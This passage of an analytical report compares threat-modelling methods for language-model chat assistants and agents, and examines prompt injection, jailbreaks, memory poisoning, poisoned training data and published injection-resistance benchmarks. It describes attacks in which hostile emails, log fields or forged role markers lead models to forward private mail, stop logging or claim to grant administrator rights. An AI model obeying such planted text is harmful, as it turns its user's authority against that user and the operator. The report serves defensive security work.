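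Denial of service becomes resource exhaustion, because generating an answer takes far more computing than checking a request. An attacker can write inputs that make the model use as much time and computing as possible. Moia and colleagues also describe a thief who uses a stolen access key to run up the owner's bill. A planted review that makes the assistant refuse every question about refunds fits neither case, because the service still runs cheaply and normally. But it is no use to customers asking about refunds, so the attack counts as a loss of availability under Mauri and Damiani's definition, which requires useful outputs.

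### Jailbreaks and privilege

The last letter is the most debatable. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz turn elevation of privilege into alignment bypass, and argue that getting round a model's safety guardrails amounts to gaining a privilege. The argument has some merit, because a customer who obtains an output that the operator has barred customers from having has exceeded what customers are allowed to do.

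On the login page, however, a privilege is something that code checks, such as access to an administrator's session. A customer who persuades the assistant to write a rude poem about the courier gains no such access. The remedies also differ, because an engineer can usually add a missing permission check, while safety training and filters only make a jailbreak less likely to work. A team that classifies the poem as elevation of privilege may look for a permission to tighten when none exists.

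The comparison becomes much closer once the model can call tools. If a customer talks the shop's assistant into requesting a $500 refund, and the refund code has no limit of its own, the customer has used the shop's authority to do something he could not do himself. This is elevation of privilege in the original sense.

Moia and colleagues define elevation of privilege as gaining unauthorised control of the model or of system resources, which is broad enough to include a jailbreak. But when they analyse a chatbot on a user's own device, they place jailbreaks under spoofing, tampering and information disclosure, in an entry about an attacker who impersonates the user. That entry doesn't fit an owner who jailbreaks her own chatbot, because she isn't impersonating anyone. The choice of category matters little if the team finds the attack either way, but it matters more if the team uses the category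 to choose a defence.

### The trial of the 2026 framework

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their framework on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small language model. The chatbot ran in a sandbox, answered questions about a fictional company's products by retrieving documents, and read customers' emails. The researchers concluded that the emails were a critical route for attack and that indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in a document or email, was a likely threat.

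They then wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times because the model's replies vary. An attack succeeded if the chatbot strayed outside its intended scope, disclosed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the replies independently and settled disagreements by consensus. After the first round, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz stripped markup from retrieved documents and enclosed retrieved text in markers that labelled it as a user's email.

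| Category | Successful before | Successful after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (an instruction scattered in fragments) | 90% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

Some of these rates must be rounded. Each category had 30 runs, so 85 per cent would be 25.5 successes and 75 per cent would be 22.5. The overall rate of 15 per cent would be 22.5 successes out of 150. The rounding hardly affects a fall this large, but the smaller differences between categories deserve little attention.

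The fall in direct jailbreaks from 70 to 10 per cent is harder to explain, because both changes concern retrieved text and one would expect a user to type direct jailbreaks into the chat. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do not explain it. They may have delivered some of those prompts by email, or the new system prompt may have differed in other ways.

Their printed example also bears on privilege. A complaint about an order contains a fake system message that tells the model to grant the sender administrator rights and list the users. The model replies that it has done so and prints several names and passwords. But the description of the chatbot mentions no user database and no tool that could grant rights, so the model may well have made up both the accounts and the change in rights. The reply would still count as a successful attack under the trial's rules, because the chatbot left its intended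 scope, even if nobody gained a privilege or learned a secret.

The fall from 80 to 15 per cent is reasonable evidence that the two changes helped this chatbot against these prompts. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that one sandbox and one model are a narrow basis for general claims. They also did not compare their analysis with one by a team working without the framework. Such a team might have found the same threat and chosen the same defences, since in 2025 Moia and colleagues had already listed input sanitisation and prompt formatting among the known defences. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the six reinterpreted letters helped anyone to find the defences.

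### A seventh letter for agents

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents (programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions). The new category includes prompt injection, context poisoning (planting misleading material in what the agent reads or remembers), unsafe use of tools, and subversion of the agent's reasoning.

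The extra letter is useful because a team working through the list will have to consider prompt injection when it reaches the A, and spoofing and tampering can keep their original meanings. Bandara and colleagues also tie the new threats in their examples to parts of a diagram, so a team could add them to the STRIDE chart. They place prompt injection where the agent processes the prompt, context poisoning at its memory, and unsafe tool use where it runs the tools.

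Unlike the original letters, which each describe a failed security property, the A describes how an attacker causes a failure. If the old customer review leads the assistant to reveal an address, the team could file the incident under both A and information disclosure. This overlap is only a nuisance, and STRIDE users already put up with plenty of it. A bigger drawback is that the A covers four rather different attacks, and a beginner still needs to be told what they are.

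ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Three models that can read images examine a system diagram and propose threats, and a language model combines their answers. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 synthetic records. Before this training, one model identified only prompt injection in an example diagram, but afterwards it also identified context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

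This shows that the models learned to look for the new category, but Bandara and colleagues' claim that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification" needs more support. They set aside a sixth of the records for testing, yet they publish only training curves and example outputs, with no accuracy figure. They also note signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned its training examples too closely. The results also don't separate the effect of the extra letter from the effect of the training.

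### Pairing the letters with severity scores

Moia and colleagues extend STRIDE by giving each threat a severity score. They analyse four scenarios: training a model for a chatbot, running a chatbot on a user's device, building a language model into a cloud application, and running an agent. They give each threat one or more STRIDE letters, a list of possible defences, and a score out of 10 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on factors such as how complex the attack is, what access it requires, and how badly it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

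| Scenario | Threat | Letters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Attacker poses as a software supplier | S, T, D, E | 8.9 |
| Chatbot on a device | Nobody logs malicious actions | R | 3.8 |
| Cloud application | Malicious web page changes the model's behaviour | T, I, D | 5.9 |
| Agent | Hidden instruction in an email makes the agent run malicious code | T, I, D, E | 7.1 |

The web page and the email both use indirect prompt injection, but the email gets the extra E and a higher score because the agent then runs code. In this comparison, both the letters and the score depend on what the surrounding software lets the model do, which is useful to know when deciding whether to connect another tool.

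The scores are less informative about the model itself, because Moia and colleagues assume that each target has the weakness being scored. A score therefore does not measure how often the team's own model would obey a malicious email. Severity also depends on the scoring system. The theft of a user's access key is medium under CVSS and critical under OWASP's risk rating. Moia and colleagues point out that an insider threat gets the same CVSS score whether the shop runs its own servers or rents them, although renting also exposes it to another company's staff.

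### STRIDE around the model and inside the conversation

Much of a chat system is ordinary software, and the original STRIDE questions still work well for that part. Moia and colleagues list eleven threats for their agent scenario. By a rough count, seven could appear in a threat model for a product with no language model, including a fake server, a dishonest insider, missing logs and an access key hidden in an app. They also cite an incident in which a problem with open-source software led ChatGPT to leak active users' names, email addresses and payment details, which STRIDE's original category of information disclosure already covers.

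STRIDE is weaker when every component works as designed and the threat comes from the text itself. Suppose an old customer review entered the database through the proper form, the search retrieved it correctly, and the model received it over a secure connection. STRIDE's categories cover whether somebody altered the review or posed as its author, but not whether the model will treat the review as an instruction, so somebody on the team has to know that it might.

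A team working through the STRIDE letters may also overlook mistakes that involve no attacker. Moia and colleagues restrict their review to security and privacy, and leave out hate speech and other unethical outputs. If the assistant gives an honest customer the wrong deadline for returning a coat, the answer is not a useful output, so Mauri and Damiani's definition of availability probably comes closest to covering the mistake, but few security engineers would look for it under denial of service.

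## What can go wrong? Threat lists written for language models

Lists written for language models explicitly name threats such as indirect prompt injection, but someone has to choose which threats to include. A product team has time for perhaps ten headings, while Moia and colleagues still had 436 papers on the security and privacy of language models to read after discarding those whose titles or abstracts looked irrelevant.

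The lists differ in what they leave out, as one feature shows. Suppose a chat assistant summarises a user's new emails and answers questions about old ones. The plug-in that connects it to the mailbox can also send and delete messages, though neither task requires this. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an attack on a very similar assistant, in which a stranger sends an email that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the stranger.

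### PHANTOM-B

Shostack released PHANTOM-B in July 2026 as a counterpart to STRIDE for language models. Its letters stand for eight threats, and he credits ChatGPT with the acrostic in his acknowledgements. A team still applies STRIDE to the whole system, then looks for ways each of the eight threats could occur in each part that runs or calls a model. The questions below are Shostack's, shortened, and the answers for the email assistant are invented.

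| Threat | Question | One answer for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | How could someone inject instructions? | A stranger's email tells the assistant to forward password-reset messages |
| Hallucination | What if false statements exceed our hopes? | A summary moves a job interview from Tuesday to Thursday |
| Anthropomorphization | Are we treating the model as a person? | The team asks the model never to obey emails, and trusts it to comply |
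| Non-explainability | When must we justify the output, and to whom? | A user asks why the summary left out a court deadline, and nobody knows |
| Training issues | What if the training data is faulty, by accident or by design? | A phrase planted in the training data makes the model call any email that contains it safe |
| Over-reliance | What does the model decide, and what does it control? | The assistant deletes mail it has judged unimportant, and nobody checks |
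| Missing security engineering | Have we done the other security work, and do we control who sees the data? | The plug-in logs in with an account that can open every user's mailbox |
| Biases | What biases does the model have, and are they acceptable here? | The assistant ranks mail in imperfect English as less important |

Most of these threats need no attacker, so PHANTOM-B covers ground that STRIDE leaves largely bare.

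Prompt injection is the best known of the eight. Shostack has put a harmless example on his own website, where he uses a comment to tell any language model that summarises the page to recommend his training courses. He considers the problem unsolvable at present and treats a successful injection mainly as a sign that other controls are missing. The damage depends on what the model can do. For example, an injected instruction to forward email will fail if the assistant has no way to send it.

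People use "hallucination" for output that conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense. The word suggests an occasional lapse, but Shostack points out that a model produces true and false statements by the same process of prediction. An invented book reference is easy to expose because nobody can find the book, but a wrong interview date in an email summary is harder to notice because the user wanted the summary to avoid opening the email. Shostack also writes that language models are "shockingly bad at math", which is not true of the strongest models of 2026. A cheaper model might still add up a user's invoices wrongly, but a team can easily test the one it uses.

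Anthropomorphization is the mistake people make when they attribute human traits to a model. Shostack's example is expecting that telling a model not to do something will make it less likely to do it. In the white paper he only wonders whether mentioning the forbidden act might make it more likely. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a summary of his talk at the Black Hat security conference, says such instructions "tend to backfire". He cites no test in either place. The email team could test this by comparing how often the assistant obeys hostile emails with and without the instruction.

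Non-explainability is about whether the team can explain the assistant's behaviour, since the model's own explanations are unreliable. If the user asks the assistant why it left out the court deadline, it will give a plausible answer that may be unrelated to the real cause. Repeating the request may not reveal the cause either, because the next summary might include the deadline.

Training issues and biases both arise before a caller chooses a model, but they need different tests. Shostack describes bias as a statistical departure from a baseline, and people can reasonably disagree about the baseline. A team could detect a bias by giving the assistant several hundred emails in different styles of English. Poisoned training data may affect only messages that contain a particular phrase, and this test would miss the problem unless one of the emails contained that phrase. Bias can also cause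 a company to break the law, for example if it lets the assistant sort job applications and nobody reviews the results.

Over-reliance is perhaps too broad a heading. Shostack uses it for people who accept a model's output to save effort or avoid responsibility, such as the student on one of his courses who called a model's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries. He also uses it for models with too much access, such as one with full control of a computer. A team would have to give users who have stopped checking summaries a reason to start again, but it would address the second problem by reducing the model's access. If the team wrote down only "over-reliance", it might fix one and forget the other.

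The M, missing security engineering, is more a reminder to do standard security engineering than a threat. Shostack + Associates says it removed everything that this work should already catch. A stolen access key, a missing log and an account that can open every mailbox all belong under this heading, so a team that rushes through it could miss a lot.

Shostack wrote PHANTOM-B for callers, among whom he counts teams that run a downloaded model themselves. He left out defences because he thinks that other guides cover them amply and that they change faster than the threats. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* also criticises much AI guidance for setting tasks nobody will do, such as regularly reviewing a model's outputs, which businesses won't pay for. Leaving out defences keeps the list short, but a beginner who has found eight threats still has no help with the third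 of the four questions. Some defences also hardly change. Read-only access to the mailbox would stop the forwarding attack, and limiting a program to the access it needs is very old advice.

He also intends the eight headings to prompt ideas, not to classify threats. If a model gives a wrong date and the user doesn't check it, the problem involves both hallucination and over-reliance, but the team only needs to record it once. This avoids disputes such as whether a jailbreak counts as elevation of privilege. But it makes different teams' work harder to compare, because they may list the same problem under different headings.

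All the evidence that PHANTOM-B works comes from Shostack + Associates, the firm that made it. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says that the firm developed and validated it with hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and major financial institutions, and that a team can apply it in under an hour. He does not say how many teams took part, what they found, or what they would have found with STRIDE alone. The firm sells training in threat modelling, and its *PHANTOM-B goes to Black Hat* calls the tool "practical and validated" while advertising a four-day course. Three months after the release, nobody outside the firm appears to have published a trial. The list is free, so a team can easily test whether it helps, but for now the main reason to use it is that its eight headings look sensible.

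### The OWASP lists

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of weaknesses. For each entry, a developer reads the attack scenarios, checks whether the product has the weakness, and chooses among the suggested fixes. A developer can use the ranking to decide where to start. The ten entries, in order, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index that retrieval searches), and improper output handling.

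Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, project co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, the practitioners' vote determines three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter.

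The vote and the incident count give very different rankings to two entries that matter to the email assistant. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may well be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare, or if companies seldom publicly reported it when a hostile email fooled their own assistant.

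Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom even though it ranked near the top by incidents, and it ended up seventh on the list. A team that ran out of time after five entries would never get to misinformation, which includes the wrong interview date.

OWASP's entry on excessive agency is more precise than Shostack's "over-reliance" because it separates three causes. The email plug-in has a sending function it doesn't need, its login carries permission to send, and the assistant can act without anyone's approval. OWASP gives a remedy for each: a plug-in that can only read mail, a login with read-only scope, and a requirement that the user press "send" on every draft. Limiting how many messages the assistant can send per hour would only reduce the damage.

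Even if a plug-in is read-only, private text can still leak through the model's reply, a threat that comes under improper output handling. Some chat windows automatically load pictures and other material from web addresses in the reply. A hostile email could make the model write an address that contains private text, and the window would send that text to the attacker's server when it tried to load the picture. None of PHANTOM-B's eight headings would readily bring to mind this threat or unbounded consumption, where a stranger might send emails that make the model do expensive work.

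Shostack objects that a team cannot learn from a list of general weaknesses how its own system will fail. He is right, but his eight threats are just as general until a team applies them to its diagram, and it can do the same with OWASP's entries. He also objects to duplication: the 2025 edition had separate entries for sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage, which STRIDE covers together as information disclosure. The 2026 edition, which came out after his white paper, widened the system prompt entry into hidden context exposure. The overlap remains, but the wider entry at least helps a team remember that tool descriptions and retrieved policies can leak too.

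In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate OWASP list for agents. According to Invicti, the older list covers a model that is a component of an application, and the newer one covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The email assistant is a component as long as it only summarises. If it sends replies or keeps notes between conversations, the team needs both lists.

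The entries on the agent list are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents. For the email assistant, memory poisoning is probably the most useful addition. A hostile email might lead the assistant to save a note that the user's accountant has a new address, and the note would remain after the user deleted the email.

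Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the ten risks as the "lived experience" of early adopters, though they name an incident for only six of them. Their example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, let an attacker extract data without the user clicking anything. They name no incident for trust exploitation, which Auth0, a company that sells login software, summarizes as exploiting an agent's human-like and persuasive manner to push users into unsafe actions. That description implies that someone is exploiting the users' trust, but users can make Shostack's mistake of anthropomorphization on their own.

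### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' methods from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting data out. A team typically starts with an attack it has seen or imagined and finds the technique that matches each step. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, the agent program that Zhang and colleagues audited. It also looked for chokepoints, which are the techniques that attackers rely on. A defence at a chokepoint can block several attacks.

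The attack on the email assistant has perhaps four steps. The attacker learns which tools the assistant has, sends an email with hidden instructions, gets the assistant to collect private messages, and has it send them out. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for discovering an agent's tool definitions and for taking data through its tools. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers the last step, in which the attacker hides the data in the inputs of an action that looks legitimate. The action might be sending an email, editing a document or changing a customer record. A team that removed the assistant's ability to send mail would know from this entry to check whether the assistant can still edit shared documents. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* adds the possibility that the mail plug-in itself carries the hostile instructions.

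This detail takes effort to use. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques in November 2025, up from 66 techniques a month earlier. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, and that a project which finished a phase in April helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. It also describes a new filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, which should help a small team decide what to read. A team that cites ATLAS in a threat model should record the version, or later readers may not know which techniques the team considered.

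The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary because it has found that teams without one overlook risks or reduce threat modelling to ticking boxes. ATLAS is so large that it could easily become a checklist itself. This is less likely if a team starts from the arrows on its own diagram and looks up only the attacks that could follow them.

### The lists compared on the email assistant

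| What goes wrong | PHANTOM-B | OWASP, LLM applications | OWASP, agents | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the assistant forward private messages | Prompt injection, over-reliance | Prompt injection, excessive agency | Goal hijack, tool misuse | Prompt injection, exfiltration through a tool |
| A summary gives the wrong interview date | Hallucination | Misinformation | Cascading failures, if other agents act on it | Outside its scope |
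| The user deletes emails after reading only the summaries | Over-reliance | Misinformation, in part | No direct entry | Outside its scope |
| The assistant ranks mail in imperfect English last | Biases | No entry of its own | No entry | Outside its scope |

All four lists cover the forwarding attack, so a team that worries only about data theft could use whichever it finds easiest. The remaining failures involve no attacker, and ATLAS leaves them out by design. PHANTOM-B covers all of them, but with the least detail. A team could probably find everything in the table in a first session with PHANTOM-B and OWASP's entry on excessive agency. It could turn to ATLAS to trace a particular attack step by step.

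The comparison makes the lists look a little more useful than they are, because matching a known failure to a heading is easier than discovering the failure from the heading alone. A beginner who reads "misinformation" may think of fake news rather than an interview.

Some failures are not on any of these lists. For example, a user might ask the assistant to study a colleague's emails and write a convincing message in the colleague's name. The user is allowed to use the assistant, and the assistant works as designed, but someone else is harmed. Neither PHANTOM-B nor either OWASP list has an entry for this, so a team would have to think of it on its own.

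### Shostack's ratings, and MAESTRO

Shostack's white paper includes a table that compares his own tool, PHANTOM-B, with six alternatives. The ratings are his judgement and are not based on measurements. Three of the alternatives are relevant here, including MAESTRO, a method for threat modelling AI agents layer by layer.

| Tool | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Uniqueness of threats | Detail |
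|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Low | Low | High | Low |
| ATLAS | High | High | Medium | High |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| MAESTRO | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

The ratings for effort and detail look fair on the email example, but OWASP's low score for uniqueness is more debatable. Shostack gives it because some entries are special cases of STRIDE threats. A chat window that leaks private text by loading a picture is a case of information disclosure, but such examples are the main reason a list of this kind is useful.

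Shostack objects that MAESTRO does not use or align with the four questions, and he raises this in connection with the "very high" rating for effort to learn. This is a bigger drawback for a team that already organises its work around the questions, since it would have to learn a second procedure or translate between the two. Shostack says he has not evaluated whether MAESTRO finds threats that the other lists miss. A team could in principle answer "what can go wrong?" by going through an agent's layers and keep the other three questions as they are.

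## Prompt injection and the missing boundary between data and instructions

Prompt injection challenges the four-question method more than any other threat listed for language models. A threat model of ordinary software puts a trust boundary where outside data enters and relies on code at that boundary to stop the data from acting as a command, but no code can do this inside a language model.

### How a database keeps data apart from commands

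Suppose the shop's website lets a customer look up an order by its number. The website sends the database a command in SQL, the usual language for this, and a careless programmer builds the command by pasting in whatever the customer typed:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '1042'`

The database uses the quotation marks to determine where the customer's entry begins and ends, but customers can type quotation marks too. If someone enters `1042' OR '1'='1`, the command now selects every order whose number is 1042 or for which 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns all the orders. This attack is called SQL injection, and it works because the database reads part of the data as part of the command.

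Programmers prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?`, and sends the customer's entry separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so the entry can only be a value to compare with order numbers. An attacker who enters `1042' OR '1'='1` gets nothing, because no order has that number. The fix doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and repeated attempts are no more likely to succeed. A team can note the fix on the diagram and cross this threat off for that arrow.

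### One sequence of tokens

The shop's chat assistant has no boundary between data and instructions. Everything in its context window reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence in the old customer review can change the probabilities of the next token just as a sentence in the system prompt can. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes prompt injection to processing instructions and untrusted data in the same context.

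Markers around a customer's review do not separate data from instructions as reliably as a placeholder in a database query does, even if the software reserves markers that no customer can type. A database engine always treats the text that fills a placeholder as data, whereas a model has only learned from examples how much weight to give text between certain markers.

A model's learned distinction between data and instructions can be rather superficial. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites research in which models seemed to infer who was speaking from the form of the text rather than its true source. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) summarises a test by Chang and colleagues in which forged role markers inside tool results raised the attack success rate from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent. Software that strips out forged markers should undo most of that rise, but it would not stop the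 roughly 5 per cent of attacks that succeeded without them.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns security professionals not to expect a fix for prompt injection like the parameterised query. David C contrasts databases, which treat commands and data differently, with language models, which only predict the next token. The fixes for SQL injection enforce the distinction that databases already make. Developers can train a language model to prioritise instructions, mark the data for it or try to detect attacks, but each of these imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

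He thinks a better comparison is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose the shop has a program that saves invoices and can write to any file on the server. A customer who has no access to the price list asks the program to save an invoice under the price list's file name, and the program overwrites the price list. An engineer can prevent this because the program can identify which customer made the request and check whether that customer may write to that file.

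With a language model, the engineer can check much less. When the assistant requests a refund, the request may come from the customer's complaint, the returns policy or an instruction in the old review, and nothing in the request shows which. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy".

In one place he thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully remove the risk, and in another he treats this as certain. His argument supports only the weaker claim. It shows that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees resistance to injection, but a system without a guarantee can still fail very rarely, and its failure rate can only be found by measuring it.

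David C concludes that a team should assume an attacker can use any tool the model can call, so protection should come mainly from ordinary code that limits what the system can do. He likes a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text drops to that person's privileges. An email assistant that had just read a stranger's message could then do only what the stranger could do.

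He has little faith in filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly, and he distrusts any product whose makers claim it stops injection. Logs may help, since failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still testing attacks. Residual risk belongs in the threat model, and if the business can't tolerate it, a language model may be the wrong tool.

### Who attacks and who suffers

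Prompt injection and jailbreaks have different victims, although people often use the terms interchangeably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks.

| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Usual victim | Boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user | The operator | Between the user's requests and the operator's instructions |
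| Indirect injection | An outsider whose text the system reads | The user, the operator or both | Between material to read and instructions to follow |
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | Other people, or the user | Between what the model can produce and what its developer trained it to refuse |

Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* mentions people getting customer-service chatbots to write code. This is direct injection, and the operator pays for the computing. It isn't a jailbreak, because developers train their models to write code. A user who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon has jailbroken it, even if no operator has given it any instructions. One message can do both, for example by getting a shop's assistant to explain how to make a weapon.

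Indirect injection is the hardest of the three to fit into a conventional threat model because the user is innocent. The email assistant's user has logged in properly and asked for a summary. An indirect attacker uses that user's authority, whereas a direct attacker starts with the authority of his own account. A researcher at the vendor Ox Security makes the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*: "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

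### Flows inside the boundary

Once untrusted text has entered the context window, nobody can rule out that it has steered the model. The team therefore has to treat the reply and every tool call, even those that look routine, as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text the model has read.

This invalidates the rule, used for the healthcare assistant, that flows inside a trust boundary need no analysis. The rule is usually reasonable in ordinary software because code at the boundary has already checked the data or made it harmless. In a chat system, hostile text remains as dangerous after it crosses the boundary as when it arrived, even if it has been stored for a week.

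An executive at the security company Check Point told Clubic about a firm whose AI agents read its security logs for signs of attack. Attackers used a free-text field in a web request's headers to write an instruction to stop logging traffic from a certain address for ten minutes. An agent read it and stopped logging, and the attackers later sent a message telling it to start again. On a diagram, the log is a data store inside the boundary, so a team that followed the rule would never have examined the arrow from the log to the agent. This is one vendor's anecdote about an unnamed firm, but the same path exists in any system where a model reads logs that contain text from outsiders.

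Memory can lengthen the delay. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes a specialist who warns that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. He adds that, so far, mainly researchers have demonstrated such attacks. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that poisoned memory was one of their methods.

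An attacker can sometimes rewrite the conversation history, including the half the assistant wrote. Kaya and colleagues, whose results *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* also summarises, studied 17 third-party chatbot plug-ins used by more than ten thousand websites and found that eight did not protect the history from changes. Forging the assistant's earlier messages made injection three to eight times as successful. The old method still works here, because a server that keeps its own copy of the history can ignore the forged one.

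A team that has labelled each arrow into the prompt with who wrote the text can apply the same labels to the model's output. Suppose the shop's assistant summarises each conversation in a case note, and a second assistant reads the notes to prepare refunds. The arrows into and out of the case note are both inside the shop's own systems, but both still carry the label "customers and reviewers". The team can drop the label where ordinary code accepts only a narrow value, such as an order number that belongs to this customer, although an attacker may still have chosen which of the customer's orders the number refers to.

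Applied strictly, this method labels almost everything, since every customer's message is untrusted. The labels that matter are on text whose author could gain something by manipulating the model. If the assistant reads only the customer's own messages and can look up only her orders, she gains little by tricking it into showing her those orders. If the shop then adds reviews to the context window, a reviewer may be able to reach a stranger's orders through the assistant, even though its tools haven't changed.

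### How well models resist injection now

Developers have tried to train models to distinguish instructions from data, because the architecture does not. Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy, training a model on examples where more and less trusted text conflict so that it would learn which to follow. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) credits this training with better resistance, but points out that it requires access to the model's internals, which developers who call someone else's model do not have.

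Chen and colleagues (2024) put instructions and data in separate channels, using markers that the model had been trained to follow. According to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, this cut the success rate of one kind of injection, which imitates the end of the model's answer, from 96 per cent to zero. The method is the closest analogue to the parameterised query, but it still depends on the model's training, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* warns that a model without that training may ignore the markers.

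OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker (*GPT-Red*, 2026). In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. Those tests also use GPT-Red, so the score may partly reflect training against the same attacker.

Tests by outsiders are more informative. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, ran a large public competition in indirect injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A later benchmark builds on the competition with attacks designed to make agents steal or destroy data, or spend money. Two developers have published results, each on a different selection of attacks.

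| Attacks used | Model | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 15 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,130, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,130, reported by Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| 1,810, reported by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 27.0% |
| 1,810, reported by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 8.5% |

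Astra's 8.5 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results. The safeguards also differed, as Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

The column for 15 attempts matters more to a threat model, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* recommends estimating p, the probability that a given attack succeeds, because an attacker will need about 1/p attempts. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent, that is about 500 attempts. If attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − 0.031)^15, or about 38 per cent. The measured figure is only 20 per cent, which suggests that the successes cluster in certain scenarios.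 An attacker who finds one of those scenarios will need far fewer attempts than the average implies.

Both sets consist of known attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well on these and still be vulnerable to new ones. Its system card for Opus 5 therefore also reports tests with attackers who adapt. These are the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

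| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeed | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In coding, barely one attempt in 200 succeeded, but with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios. That attacker had trained on earlier models, so one trained on Opus 5 itself might have done better. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

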